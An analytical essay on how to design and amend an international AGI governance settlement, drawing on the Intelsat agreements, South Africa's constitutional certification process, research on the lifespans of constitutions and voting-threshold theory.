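In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, which began as a partial settlement. When governments signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964, a global network of communications satellites was still a plan. They wanted it built quickly, and they put off deciding who should run it in the long term.

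The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) strongly favoured the United States. Members had votes in proportion to their share of the costs. The American member, a private company called Comsat, had 61 per cent and also managed the system, while Britain came next with 8.4 per cent. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus 12.5 points from other members, so Comsat could block them but not take them alone. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, so their arrival could not push the American share below about 50.6 per cent.

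In exchange, the other members got a timetable for reopening the terms. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and include all the members' differing views. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties aimed to have a new agreement in force by 1970. They also settled four things about that agreement in advance. It would follow the aims in the preamble, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' existing investments and give all parties a chance to help shape general policy. The interim terms would continue until the new agreement took effect.

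Talks began in 1969, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts, but the new agreement took effect only on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The 1964 agreement had listed 19 prospective members, whereas Katkin, in *Communication Breakdown?*, counts 85 nations backing the permanent organisation. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), each state received one vote in a new assembly. On the board that ran the system, votes still depended on investment, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of them. A member with 40 per cent could block most decisions, but the rest of the board, if united, could override any three members. Comsat's management contract was to end after six years, when an international staff would take over.

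The United States did not have to accept any of this. The new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the cost shares, so it could not pass without American consent. If talks had failed, the interim terms would have stayed in force. Forethought regards the promise to renegotiate as what the United States gave in exchange for a quick start on favourable terms, but that does not explain why it later conceded so much. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, argued that a single agency could no longer accommodate everyone's political interests once people knew the technology's full potential. Other governments wanted their own systems, and the 1973 terms let members build them after consulting the assembly, which could only make recommendations. The United States probably made these concessions partly because a global telephone network needs other countries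 to use it. A country that leads in AGI may need its partners much less, so people drafting AI settlements should not count on similar concessions.

### South Africa, 1993 to 1996

South Africa's negotiators faced a more dangerous version of the same problem. The white minority government knew it would lose the first election in which everyone could vote, so it wanted to settle the constitution beforehand, while it still had bargaining power. The African National Congress (ANC) expected to win, so it wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution after the vote.

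South Africa's negotiators compromised in 1993 by agreeing to two constitutions in sequence. An interim one would govern the country from the election of April 1994, and the new parliament, sitting as a constitutional assembly, would have two years to write its replacement. But the negotiators attached 34 principles that the final text had to satisfy, including regular elections, an independent judiciary, protected rights and real powers for the provinces. A new constitutional court would compare the text with the principles, and the text could not take effect until the court certified it. The assembly could not amend the principles or the certification requirement.

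The final text also needed the votes of two thirds of the assembly's 490 members. The ANC won 312 seats, 15 too few to adopt a text alone. If the assembly failed to reach two thirds, a simple majority could eventually send its preferred text to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent of the vote. The ANC had won almost 63 per cent in the election, so it could have hoped to win a referendum, but the court would have had to certify the text before the vote.

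On 8 May 1996 the assembly adopted a constitution with 421 votes, about 86 per cent of its members. The court refused to certify it that September. The judges found, among other faults, that the text gave the bill of rights too little protection against amendment, did not do enough to secure the independence of some public watchdogs and left the provinces with substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution. President Nelson Mandela, the ANC's leader, had appointed those judges. The assembly accepted their ruling and revised the text. In December the court certified the new version, finding that the provinces still had less power than before, but not substantially less. The constitution took effect in February 1997.

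The principles worked because they were specific enough for judges to apply and because the majority was willing to obey the court. They protected only what the negotiators had put into them. The interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the lower house to a place in the cabinet, and the old governing party wanted power-sharing to last. The principles required it only until April 1999, and the final constitution did not extend it.

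An AI settlement could follow the same sequence, with a short list of principles now, detailed terms later and an independent body to check those terms against the principles. The court would be harder to copy, because no state has the authority to enforce a panel's rulings on two great powers.

### The price of reopening terms

Because a long deal could contain serious mistakes, Forethought also considers settling in stages. Two powers might first divide only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and promise to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. Governments that do not fully trust their own AI advisers might find this easier to sign, just as the option of a review after 30 years may have made the Antarctic Treaty easier to accept.

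Postponing the division causes trouble if one side is much stronger by then. If the odds have moved from even to 95–5, the leader in Forethought's example will want at least 63 per cent of whatever remains, and at 99–1 it will want 91 per cent. A party that postponed the division to learn more would have given up the protection that made an early deal attractive. Because both sides would see the deadline coming, they might also spend the last years of the agreement racing for a better bargaining position, and each might break the agreement early for fear that the other was about to.

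A shift in power can also correct an injustice. O'Keefe cites companies that had won extremely favourable contracts in the colonies. After independence, the new governments insisted on renegotiating the contracts and regarded this as part of decolonisation. Drafters who protect the original terms from every change in bargaining power would also protect terms like these.

O'Keefe suggests writing down in advance what will happen if talks fail, so that the stronger party has a reason to agree. The contract might impose a heavy penalty on it, for example. Intelsat's fallback gave the leading member a reason not to agree, since it would have kept its interim privileges if talks had failed. Two AI powers could agree that, if they have no new terms after a year, a neutral panel will divide the resources still in dispute within limits that the powers set now.

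A fallback like this works only while the leader still has something to lose by ignoring it. Drafters therefore risk more by postponing the loser's guaranteed minimum than by postponing the definition of a dangerous model. Better knowledge should improve the definition, although each side will still argue for the version that suits it. The minimum will only get harder to secure once the parties can tell who will have to provide it.

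## What makes constitutions last: the evidence

South Africa's interim constitution lasted less than three years, as its drafters intended. Most constitution-makers hope their work will last for generations, but it usually doesn't. The fullest evidence on why some constitutions outlive others comes from a working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. In it, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every national constitution since 1789 and work out what the long-lived ones had in common. They later expanded it into a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009).

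### When a constitution counts as dead

The 2007 paper covers 792 constitutions and leaves out Britain. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

On their definition, a constitution dies when a government formally suspends it, or when people replace it without following its own amendment procedure. By this test, the American founders replaced the Articles of Confederation rather than amending them. The size of the change doesn't matter. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Such cases are unusual, though. When they compared texts on 92 features, the correlation was 0.98 between constitutions before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between constitutions and their replacements.

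The definition also ignores what the drafters wanted. South Africa's interim constitution counts as an early death, although it did its job.

### How long constitutions last

Published figures for the typical lifespan of a constitution disagree. Cambridge University Press advertises *The Endurance of National Constitutions* with the statement that only half of constitutions live more than nine years, while a University of Illinois page on the book has the same sentence with nineteen. The book's own figure is nineteen years, which is an average. Its *Conclusion* (published online in 2012) calls this the "predicted life expectancy" of a constitution, and *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) calls it the "average predicted age at death". It happens to match the nineteen years that Jefferson proposed.

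The nine-year figure is probably a median that makes no allowance for constitutions still in force. Without that allowance, a constitution adopted in 2000 and still in force in 2006 is counted as having ended after six years, which makes constitutions look more fragile than they are. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), an early draft of the working paper, gave a median of eight years and a mean of 14.9, apparently without this correction. The 2007 version gives a mean of 17 years. With the correction, it estimates that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and that 19 per cent last 50.

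Constitutions have lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average lifespan fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

The hazard rate is the share of constitutions that die at a given age, out of those that reach it. In a 2009 I-CONnect blog post, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, Elkins quoted the book's estimates, which peak at 27 deaths per 1,000 at age 15 and fall to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These rates look too low. Even if 27 in every 1,000 died each year, half would live to about 25, which is longer than the 2007 paper's estimates allow. That paper's hazard rate also peaks at different ages, around 10 and 35. In both versions, though, the risk stays high for decades, so surviving the first few years does not make a constitution safe.

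### Why parties replace a bargain

The authors explain these deaths with a theory of renegotiation, which treats a constitution as a bargain. As Friedman (2014) summarises it in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, whether the parties keep the bargain depends on whether they would do better under other terms, what they would suffer for breaking it and how easily they can adjust it. A lost war or an economic crisis may leave some of them wanting new terms. They can then amend the constitution or replace it, and they will replace it if that is easier. The difficulty depends partly on the votes they have to win and the resistance they have to overcome.

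The 2007 paper applies similar reasoning to a president who wants more power than the constitution allows. She can obey the constitution, change it legally through an amendment or a favorable court ruling, or disregard it. Her choice depends on how difficult the legal route is and on whether other politicians and citizens would resist. A written text makes it easier for them to resist together, because they can all see which rule she has broken.

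Presidential term limits in Latin America illustrate all three choices. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas's re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, and oversaw new constitutions in 1993 and 1999 that let them stay longer. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had easier amendment procedures, and used them to lift the limits. In Mexico the one-term limit held, which the authors attribute to Mexicans' great respect for their 1917 constitution.

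The theory predicts that constitutions will last longer if they are easy to amend, partly because ambitious presidents will not need to destroy them. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, the constitutions outlasted their term limits. This counts as a success in a study of lifespans, but a drafter who wrote the limit to stop presidents from staying on would call it a failure.

### Shocks and design

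To separate the effect of a constitution's design from that of its circumstances, the authors used a survival model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to compare patients' risks of dying. The model starts with the risk at each age and multiplies it by a factor for each feature of the text, the country and the year. A factor of 2 doubles the risk, and a factor of 0.5 halves it. These are some of the 2007 estimates:

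| Event or feature | Factor |
|---|---|
| A coup in the same year or the two years before | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| A court that can review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |
| The longest text, compared with the shortest | 0.26 |
| The easiest amendment procedure, compared with the hardest | 0.05 |

Each neighbour that adopts a new constitution adds to the risk that a country will replace its own, and three doing so within five years raise that risk by about 40 per cent. Moves towards autocracy also raise it, while moves towards democracy make no clear difference once the model accounts for other events. Yet more than half of constitutions survive major shocks, and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) think design helps to explain which ones do. Their book's statistical chapter, *An Epidemiological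 Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, compares the effect of good design with that of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths among riders by 39 per cent.

They single out flexibility, inclusion and specificity. Flexibility has by far the strongest support. The factor of 0.05 exaggerates its effect, because few countries are at either end of the scale, but the effect is still large in a more ordinary comparison. A constitution whose amendment procedure is one standard deviation easier than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one whose procedure is one standard deviation harder than average.

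It was hard to rate how difficult each amendment procedure was, because it is not obvious whether a referendum is harder to win than votes in two successive parliaments. The researchers estimated which procedures went with frequent amendments, after allowing for other causes of reform, and scored each constitution by the number of amendments they would expect from its procedure. Constitutions with a reviewing court had a 43 per cent lower risk of ending, perhaps because courts can also keep a text up to date by reinterpreting it.

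Inclusion means that many groups take part in writing and approving the constitution, so that more people know what it contains and want to defend it. The 2007 evidence that inclusion helps constitutions last is thin. Approval by the public or by an elected convention lowered the risk of a constitution ending only in democracies, and the result was only marginally significant. The authors advise caution about marginal results because they had to fill in missing data. Constitutions written under foreign occupation did not end noticeably sooner than others. Friedman reports clearer results from the book, in which publicly ratified constitutions lasted longer and those written under occupation were less stable.

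Specificity is how much a constitution covers and in how much detail. In 2007 the authors measured it by length, which ranged from 165 words in Bhutan's text of 1907 to 115,325 in India's as amended to 2002. They expected longer constitutions to be replaced sooner, because detailed commitments would obstruct more presidents, but found that longer constitutions lasted longer. The book's explanation is that drafters who work through the details settle more of their conflicts at the start, and that people who have put a lot of effort into a bargain are slower to give it up. This may be true, but the authors developed the explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs testing on other cases.

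### Norway and the United States

By 2014, only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached the age of 100. Of the two oldest, Norway's 1814 constitution had been amended 316 times, in 67 different years, and the American one 27 times.

Norway's parliament can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, but only if the amendment was proposed in the previous parliament, before an election. This is harder than passing a law, but much easier than amending the American constitution. Ginsburg and Melton argue that the procedure let Norway change from a monarchy with limited powers to a parliamentary democracy under the same constitution. At first only property owners and civil servants could vote, but by 1913 amendments had extended the vote to all Norwegians over 25. An 1851 amendment ended a ban on Jews entering the country.

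Norway's constitution also survived because of decisions its drafters could not have arranged. After the German invasion of 1940, the occupiers demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government under Vidkun Quisling. He told his cabinet that he would abdicate if they advised him to agree. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that if he had given in, Norwegians might have wanted a new constitution after the war.

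According to the theory, the American constitution should not have lasted this long, because it was written by a small group of men who ignored their instructions, goes into little detail and is extremely hard to amend. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. They think nobody who wants a lasting constitution should copy it. Ginsburg and Melton say it has lasted only because the courts kept updating it, and that most countries have no courts able and willing to do so. Its age may also have made it harder to change. A 2021 follow-up to Zink and Dawes's *The Dead Hand of the Past?* (2015) found that citizens' reverence for the constitution can be an obstacle to amending it.

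One constitution out of hundreds can reasonably be treated as an exception, but another American case also fits the theory imperfectly. Friedman applied the theory to New Hampshire in what he calls a thought experiment. The state's 1776 constitution was short, had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years, although its drafters had meant it only for the war with Britain. Its replacement, still in force, originally required a new convention after seven years. The convention of 1791 made extensive changes, and voters then refused for decades to hold another. Perhaps the chance to call another convention was enough to keep people loyal to the text, or perhaps New Hampshire was calm enough in those decades for almost any constitution to survive.

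### How far to trust these findings

Easy amendment could go with a long life without causing it, because both may result from trust between rival parties. Parties that trust one another can agree to easy amendment, and they are unlikely to tear up the constitution in any case. Without that trust, each may insist on a veto, and the same mistrust may later bring the constitution down. Ginsburg and Melton come close to admitting this about detail in constitutions, which they call an indicator of political trust. The 2007 model accounts for wealth, ethnic diversity and the level of democracy, but has no measure of trust. In *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) extended the model from *The Endurance of National Constitutions* to slower influences such as geography and historical legacies, about which they thought little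 was known. The book itself supplements its statistics with case studies, partly to get a better view of causes.

New constitutions may also follow shifts in power more often than they cause them. In the 2006 draft, the probability of a new constitution was 29 per cent in the three years after a large move towards democracy and 20 per cent in the three years before it. For moves towards autocracy, the figures were 25 and 13 per cent. If new rulers often take power before they write their constitution, a better amendment procedure would not always have saved the old one.

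A constitution can last a long time without being successful. In *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law*, Hirschl (2010) compares longevity to the shelf life of a plum. A waxed supermarket plum can keep for weeks, but one fresh from the orchard is better to eat. He thinks the test of a constitution is whether it delivers what it promises, and points out that an old one may survive because powerful groups can block any change. The book's *Conclusion* partly agrees, reporting that lasting constitutions are associated with wealth and democracy, but that replacing a constitution from time to time also seems to bring some benefits.

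Chile shows that a constitution's survival doesn't mean people support it. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced the constitution of 1980, which is still in force after many amendments. In a 2020 referendum, almost four fifths of voters chose to replace it, but voters then rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023. This fits the renegotiation theory quite well, since Chileans wanted a replacement but had trouble agreeing on one.

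Democratic constitutions do no better than the rest of the sample, which includes constitutions that dictators wrote for themselves. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimated that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years. In their model, a democratic constitution lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every group strong enough to overthrow it has an interest in keeping it. Many successful ones protected the outgoing elite against the new majority, for instance by giving the elite more seats than its numbers justified. This complicates the case for flexibility, because a majority that can easily amend the constitution can also remove the protection that persuaded its opponents to accept it.

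In *A Constitution I Am Used To?*, Couto, Lopes and Albala (2025) looked for combinations of conditions that went with constitutional survival in 17 Latin American democracies, instead of estimating the average effect of each condition. They found four, in which the number of rights in the constitution was especially important. This is consistent with the earlier finding about long texts, since a constitution that makes promises to many groups gives each of them something to defend. But the study counts only four countries, Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela, as having replaced their constitutions under democracy. With so few, classifying one country differently could change the result.

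### What carries over to AI

None of the numbers apply to an AI settlement. The sample consists of national states, none of which had advanced AI during the period studied, and it includes nothing resembling a decisive strategic advantage. When a constitution ends, the country usually writes another because its people still have to live together, but governments and companies can leave an AI agreement without replacing it.

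A constitution's risk of ending falls only slowly over half a century, while an AI agreement might face its hardest test within five years. So the agreement's drafters cannot count on the kind of habits and reverence that now protect the American constitution.

The theory is more useful than the estimates. It implies that including the right parties matters more than including many. A government able to train the most capable models has no reason to help maintain a treaty that leaves it out. Public support might matter too, but mainly in countries where voters can punish leaders who break the agreement.

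Detail is probably worth the effort where a gap would start a dispute over who is in charge. Norway's drafters used 19 of their 110 articles to set out the royal succession and who would rule if the king could not. An AI treaty could be just as exact about who may inspect a data centre and who may order a shutdown. Technical detail goes out of date sooner. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

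Elkins and colleagues noted in 2007 that a rigid constitution could work well while technology changed slowly but badly when technology changed fast. This is a good reason to make an AI treaty's technical definitions easy to amend. If the parties cannot correct a useless limit on computing power, those it hampers will start weighing whether to leave.

The Latin American presidents show the danger of making every term equally easy to change. Suppose nine states build AGI together, agree that none of them may ever run it alone, and let any six amend the agreement. The leading state needs five allies to remove that ban, and it can offer each of them privileged access to the system. If they accept, the agreement will remain in force without the promise that was the reason for signing it. Norway's procedure would make this harder, because voters would have a chance to replace the politicians who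 proposed the change before it could be adopted.

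## How hard amendment should be

Suppose nine states agree to a ban on running AGI alone and must decide whether amending it should take six votes or all nine. Requiring all nine would let one honest member save the ban, but it would also let one dishonest member stop the other eight from closing a loophole it was exploiting. Economists have worked out a good deal about what this choice depends on. Political scientists disagree about how much it matters once politicians start using the rule.

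### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard account in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone choosing a voting rule should expect two kinds of cost. The first is the harm others will sometimes do her by outvoting her. It falls as the rule requires more votes and disappears under unanimity, because she can then block any decision. The second is the effort of reaching decisions, which rises steeply near unanimity because each of the last few voters can demand more in return for agreeing. Sometimes the bargaining fails and the group does nothing when it needed to act. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

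Suppose that each of the nine states loses 90 units when it is outvoted, that every measure passes with the minimum number of votes, and that no state knows which side it will be on. If six votes are enough, three states are outvoted, so each state expects to lose a third of 90, or 30 units. Suppose also that reaching a decision uses up 4 units when five votes are required, and that this amount doubles with each additional vote.

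| Votes required | Expected cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| 6 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 7 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 8 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 9 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

A threshold of seven votes is best here. If a state lost only 18 units by being outvoted, as it might on next year's budget, five votes would be best. If it lost 360, the states should insist on unanimity. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why one agreement may need several thresholds.

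The calculation assumes that no state can guess which side it will be on, but a state that expects to lead in AI can guess quite well, and it will favour the highest threshold its allies can reach.

There is also a general argument for bare majorities. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a short proof of an older result that majority rule is best if people mind an unwanted change exactly as much as they mind missing a wanted one, because it always satisfies the larger side. So anyone who defends a supermajority has to believe that bad changes do more harm than missed good ones. That is easy to believe about giving one state sole control of AGI, but much harder to believe about updating an outdated safety definition, since the missed update could have prevented a disaster.

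Supermajority requirements also change who can hold out. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting until one side reaches the required share, with each round of delay leaving members worse off. Under simple majority the median voter decides, but a supermajority requirement shifts power to voters with more extreme views. If a safety rule needs updating, the party most able to wait may well be the one the update would restrain.

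### Amending in circles

A group that can easily amend its rules may also keep cycling through the same ones. Suppose three equal blocs of states disagree about inspections. The first prefers strict inspections to light ones, and light ones to none. The second prefers light inspections to none, and none to strict ones. The third prefers no inspections to strict ones, and strict ones to light ones. Two thirds of the states then prefer strict to light, two thirds prefer light to none, and two thirds prefer none to strict, so whichever rule is in force, two thirds of them want to replace it.

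Requiring more than two thirds would end this cycle. But MacIver (2017) points out that with *N* options the group needs more than 1 − 1/*N* of the votes to prevent cycles. With ten options, that is more than 90 per cent, and no fixed share below unanimity is enough for every number of options. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) traces the same formula to papers from the 1960s and 1970s.

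Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a much smaller majority can rule out cycles if opinions are spread out in a regular way. In their model each proposal is a point in a space with one dimension for each of *n* issues. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. The ideal points must fill a region without holes or dents, and their density must be concave, which roughly means that voters are not bunched into separate camps. The required majority is then 1 − (*n*/(*n*+1))^*n*, which is 50 per cent for one issue and 55.6 per cent for two. It rises towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent, as the number of issues grows, so a 64 per cent rule is enough for any number of issues.

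The case of two issues shows where the formula comes from. Imagine voters spread evenly over a triangle, with the current rule at its centre of gravity. Any rival proposal wins the voters on its own side of a straight line. The worst line for the current rule runs through the centre, parallel to one side. It cuts off a smaller triangle with four ninths of the area and leaves the rival five ninths, or 55.6 per cent, which is the most any proposal can win.

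The result is a reasonable argument for a threshold near two thirds in a large electorate. It offers little support for that threshold among nine governments, which can easily split into camps, as the three blocs do. They might do better to forbid anyone from reopening a clause within, say, two years of its last amendment, which would at least slow any cycles.

### Rules that survive their own use

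A group can also vote to change its voting rule. Barbera and Jackson call a rule self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under that same rule. In their model, each voter has a known chance of wanting the next proposed change and cares only about being on the winning side.

One of their examples has ten voters. Four are cautious and have a 1 per cent chance of wanting any given change, while six are keen and have a 99 per cent chance. The keen voters would like four votes to be enough. If only three people want a change, they are almost certainly all keen, and any given keen voter has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If four people want it, her chance is about two in three. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters would like to require eight votes.

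Suppose the group starts with a requirement of six votes. The keen voters lower it to four. The cautious voters then have enough votes to change the rule themselves, and they raise it to eight, which the six keen voters cannot undo. Only requirements of seven and eight are self-stable in this group. In another example, with five voters, no rule is self-stable. Three of them lower the requirement from three votes to two, and the other two then raise it again.

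If all voters are equally likely to want change, they all prefer to decide by bare majority, even if that likelihood is only 1%. A voter's preferred threshold depends on how likely they are to want change compared with the others. This is a problem for AI settlements because a breakthrough can quickly make a cautious party eager for change, and parties may suddenly oppose a rule that nobody wanted to amend a year earlier.

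The remedy is a separate, harder rule for changing the voting rule. Majority rule for ordinary matters, with unanimity required to change it, is self-stable in every group that Barbera and Jackson's model covers, because at least one voter always objects to raising the majority requirement and at least one objects to lowering it. The familiar combination of majority rule with a two-thirds amendment rule often works, but it fails in a group of 16 with 11 keen members, who make up just over two thirds of the group. The model gives every voter equal weight, and Barbera and Jackson do not claim that stable rules are good ones.

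### Other ways to make amendment hard

Drafters can make amendment harder by requiring several bodies to agree instead of requiring more votes in one. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* recounts that Buchanan and Tullock recognised that a second chamber works much like a supermajority. Constitution-makers seem to treat the two as substitutes. George Tsebelis reports in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of his 2025 book, that 89 per cent of countries that require the consent of only one body also require at least two thirds of its votes. The share falls to 63 per cent where two bodies must agree and 52 per cent where three must. Bulgaria and Mongolia require three quarters of a single chamber, while Australia and Ireland require only simple majorities, but in both houses and then in a referendum.

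Requiring more bodies to approve an amendment adds protection only if different people control them. If three bodies each have an even chance of approving a proposal and decide independently, it passes one time in eight, but if one party runs all three, it passes half the time. An AI treaty that requires the signatures of a country's president, its regulator and its national AI company may in practice require only one party's approval.

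Another device is to require an election before the final vote on an amendment, as Norway does. Greece does the same and adds a five-year wait between revisions. But Contiades and Fotiadou argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that amendments hardly figure in Greek elections. People vote for the party they like, so the election lengthens the process without showing what the public thinks of the change.

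Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 constitutional amendments put to them by referendum, since each needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. If amending an AI treaty required approval by referendum in every member country, voters in any one country could block a change.

A delay can also discourage lawmakers from changing rules for their own benefit. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) describes how Greece delays some changes to its electoral system. A new system applies at the next election if two thirds of parliament support it. Otherwise it applies only from the election after that, when the parties that voted for it can be less sure of benefiting. France sets its electoral system by ordinary law. Its parliament replaced plurality voting with proportional representation in 1985, and the next parliament changed it back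 in 1986. The members of an AI project could adopt the Greek rule for changes to their own voting shares, though a member with a lead in AI might still have it when the change took effect.

### How few people can block an amendment

How hard it is to reach a given vote share also depends on whose votes are counted. Article V of the US Constitution requires three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, to ratify an amendment, so any 13 can block one. In the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states had about 14.6 million residents, or 4.4 per cent of the population of the fifty states. If each state's legislature followed a bare majority of its residents, 2.2 per cent of Americans could block a change that everyone else wanted. Counting states can also favour a minority that wants change. The 38 least populous states have only about 40 per cent of the population, though Congress would normally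 have to propose the amendment first.

The requirement has also become harder to meet as the number of states has grown. *Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden 2009) shows that the same share of votes is harder to win in a larger body. If each state independently had a 60 per cent chance of ratifying, an amendment would have had about a 17 per cent chance of winning 10 of the original 13 states, but would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of winning 38 of 50. In a larger body, the share of states that ratify is usually closer to the average of 60 per cent, so it is less likely to reach three-quarters by chance.

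On these assumptions, winning 34 states today would be about as hard as winning 10 was in 1789. The legal scholar Richard Albert quotes Dixon's estimate of 31 in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*. Neither number is exact, because real states do not decide independently. But an AI agreement that starts with a few members and is meant to grow to dozens, as Intelsat was, will become harder to amend with each new member unless its drafters let the required share fall.

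### Whether the rule matters in practice

Albert counts about 12,000 attempts to amend the American constitution and 27 successes, or roughly one in 440. Yet a century ago, under the same text of Article V, Americans adopted four amendments in less than a decade, and some members of Congress wanted to make the procedure harder. In Albert's view, the main changes by the 2020s were deeper partisan division and a habit of looking to courts and presidents for change.

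Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) concluded that a country's amendment culture matters more than its amendment rules. The paper introduced the term to mean shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable at all. Ginsburg and Melton had no survey of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. Across 790 current and former constitutions, this proxy predicted how often countries amended their constitutions. Features of the amendment procedure had no statistically significant effect, and some of the estimates were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

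This raises doubts about the earlier finding that easily amended constitutions last longer, because that study scored each procedure by the number of amendments it seemed to produce. If procedures hardly affect that number, the score may mostly reflect something other than the procedure.

Tsebelis thinks the new result comes from the method. A country's past amendment rate reflects all its lasting characteristics, which may include an amendment rule that it carried over into its next constitution. A regression that includes the past rate could then attribute the rule's effect to that rate. He also objects to counting a trivial correction and a new system of government as one amendment each, and to including dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore the constitution.

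Tsebelis's own theory is that the amount of a constitution nobody can change grows with the number of veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to an amendment, and with the share of votes each requires. A rigid rule should therefore guarantee that important amendments are rare, but a flexible rule only makes them possible, since politicians may be happy with what they have. The frequency of important amendments should then vary much more among flexible constitutions than among rigid ones. Tsebelis tested this by scoring the amendment procedures of 94 democracies, weighting their amendments by importance and using a statistical model that predicts the spread of results as well as the average. He found the pattern he expected. In his 2025 book he extended the sample to 103 democracies and classified amendments as fundamental, significant or insignificant.

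Countries with similar amendment rules can use them at very different rates, as India and Spain show. Both can make most amendments without a referendum, India with two thirds of the members voting in each house and Spain with three fifths of each house. India has adopted more than a hundred amendments since 1950, while Spain had adopted three by 2024.

Tsebelis's account fits such cases better than a theory of culture alone, but it isn't conclusive. Countries with wary politicians may both choose rigid rules and amend rarely, so the rules may not fully explain why amendments are rare. Researchers also disagree about which constitutions are rigid. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* reports almost no correlation (0.09) between Tsebelis's index and Ginsburg and Melton's across 66 countries. Tsebelis's index has a correlation of 0.78 with one by Rasch and Congleton, but only 17 countries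 appear in both.

Culture probably matters as well. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, using the cultural indices of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. More individualistic societies, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amended their constitutions more often. Once the model included these traits, the previous constitution's amendment rate, which Ginsburg and Melton had used to measure culture, no longer reliably predicted amendment. Hofstede built his original indices from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, so they are a rough guide to what a nation's legislators think about constitutions.

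Drafters of an AI settlement can therefore use the amendment rule to limit later changes but not to force them. The parties will also start without an amendment culture, so whatever they do in the first few years could become habit, even if that is leaving an obviously obsolete definition in place because nobody wants to be the first to propose an amendment.

### Protecting the amendment rule itself

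A high threshold protects nothing if a smaller majority can lower it. Until 2000, local school bonds in California needed two thirds of the votes cast, but a statewide ballot measure could change this requirement by simple majority. Barbera and Jackson describe how Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent that year after winning 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was less than the new threshold.

Hungary made the same mistake with its constitution. In 1995 its parliament added a clause requiring four fifths of its members to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could still amend the existing constitution, including that clause. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies won 263 of 386 seats, more than two thirds, with about 53 per cent of the party-list vote. They deleted the four-fifths clause that summer, and on 18 April 2011 they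 passed a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, without the support of any opposition party.

Hungary's new constitution left many subjects to "cardinal" laws, which parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. The country already had two-thirds laws, but the new list included family policy and the basic rules on taxes and pensions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in 2011 that elections mean less when a simple majority can't change ordinary policy.

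The two-thirds threshold did little to restrain the people who had set it. In 2014 Fidesz and its allies won 133 of the 199 seats in a smaller parliament, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, with about 45 per cent of the party-list vote. By April 2025 they had amended their own constitution fifteen times. The same threshold applied to the parliament elected in April 2026. A government with 133 seats can rewrite the cardinal laws and the constitution by itself, while one with 120 can take office but can't change its predecessor's pension rules without opposition votes. A two-thirds rule works as a shared restraint only if the electoral system doesn't regularly give one side two thirds of the seats.

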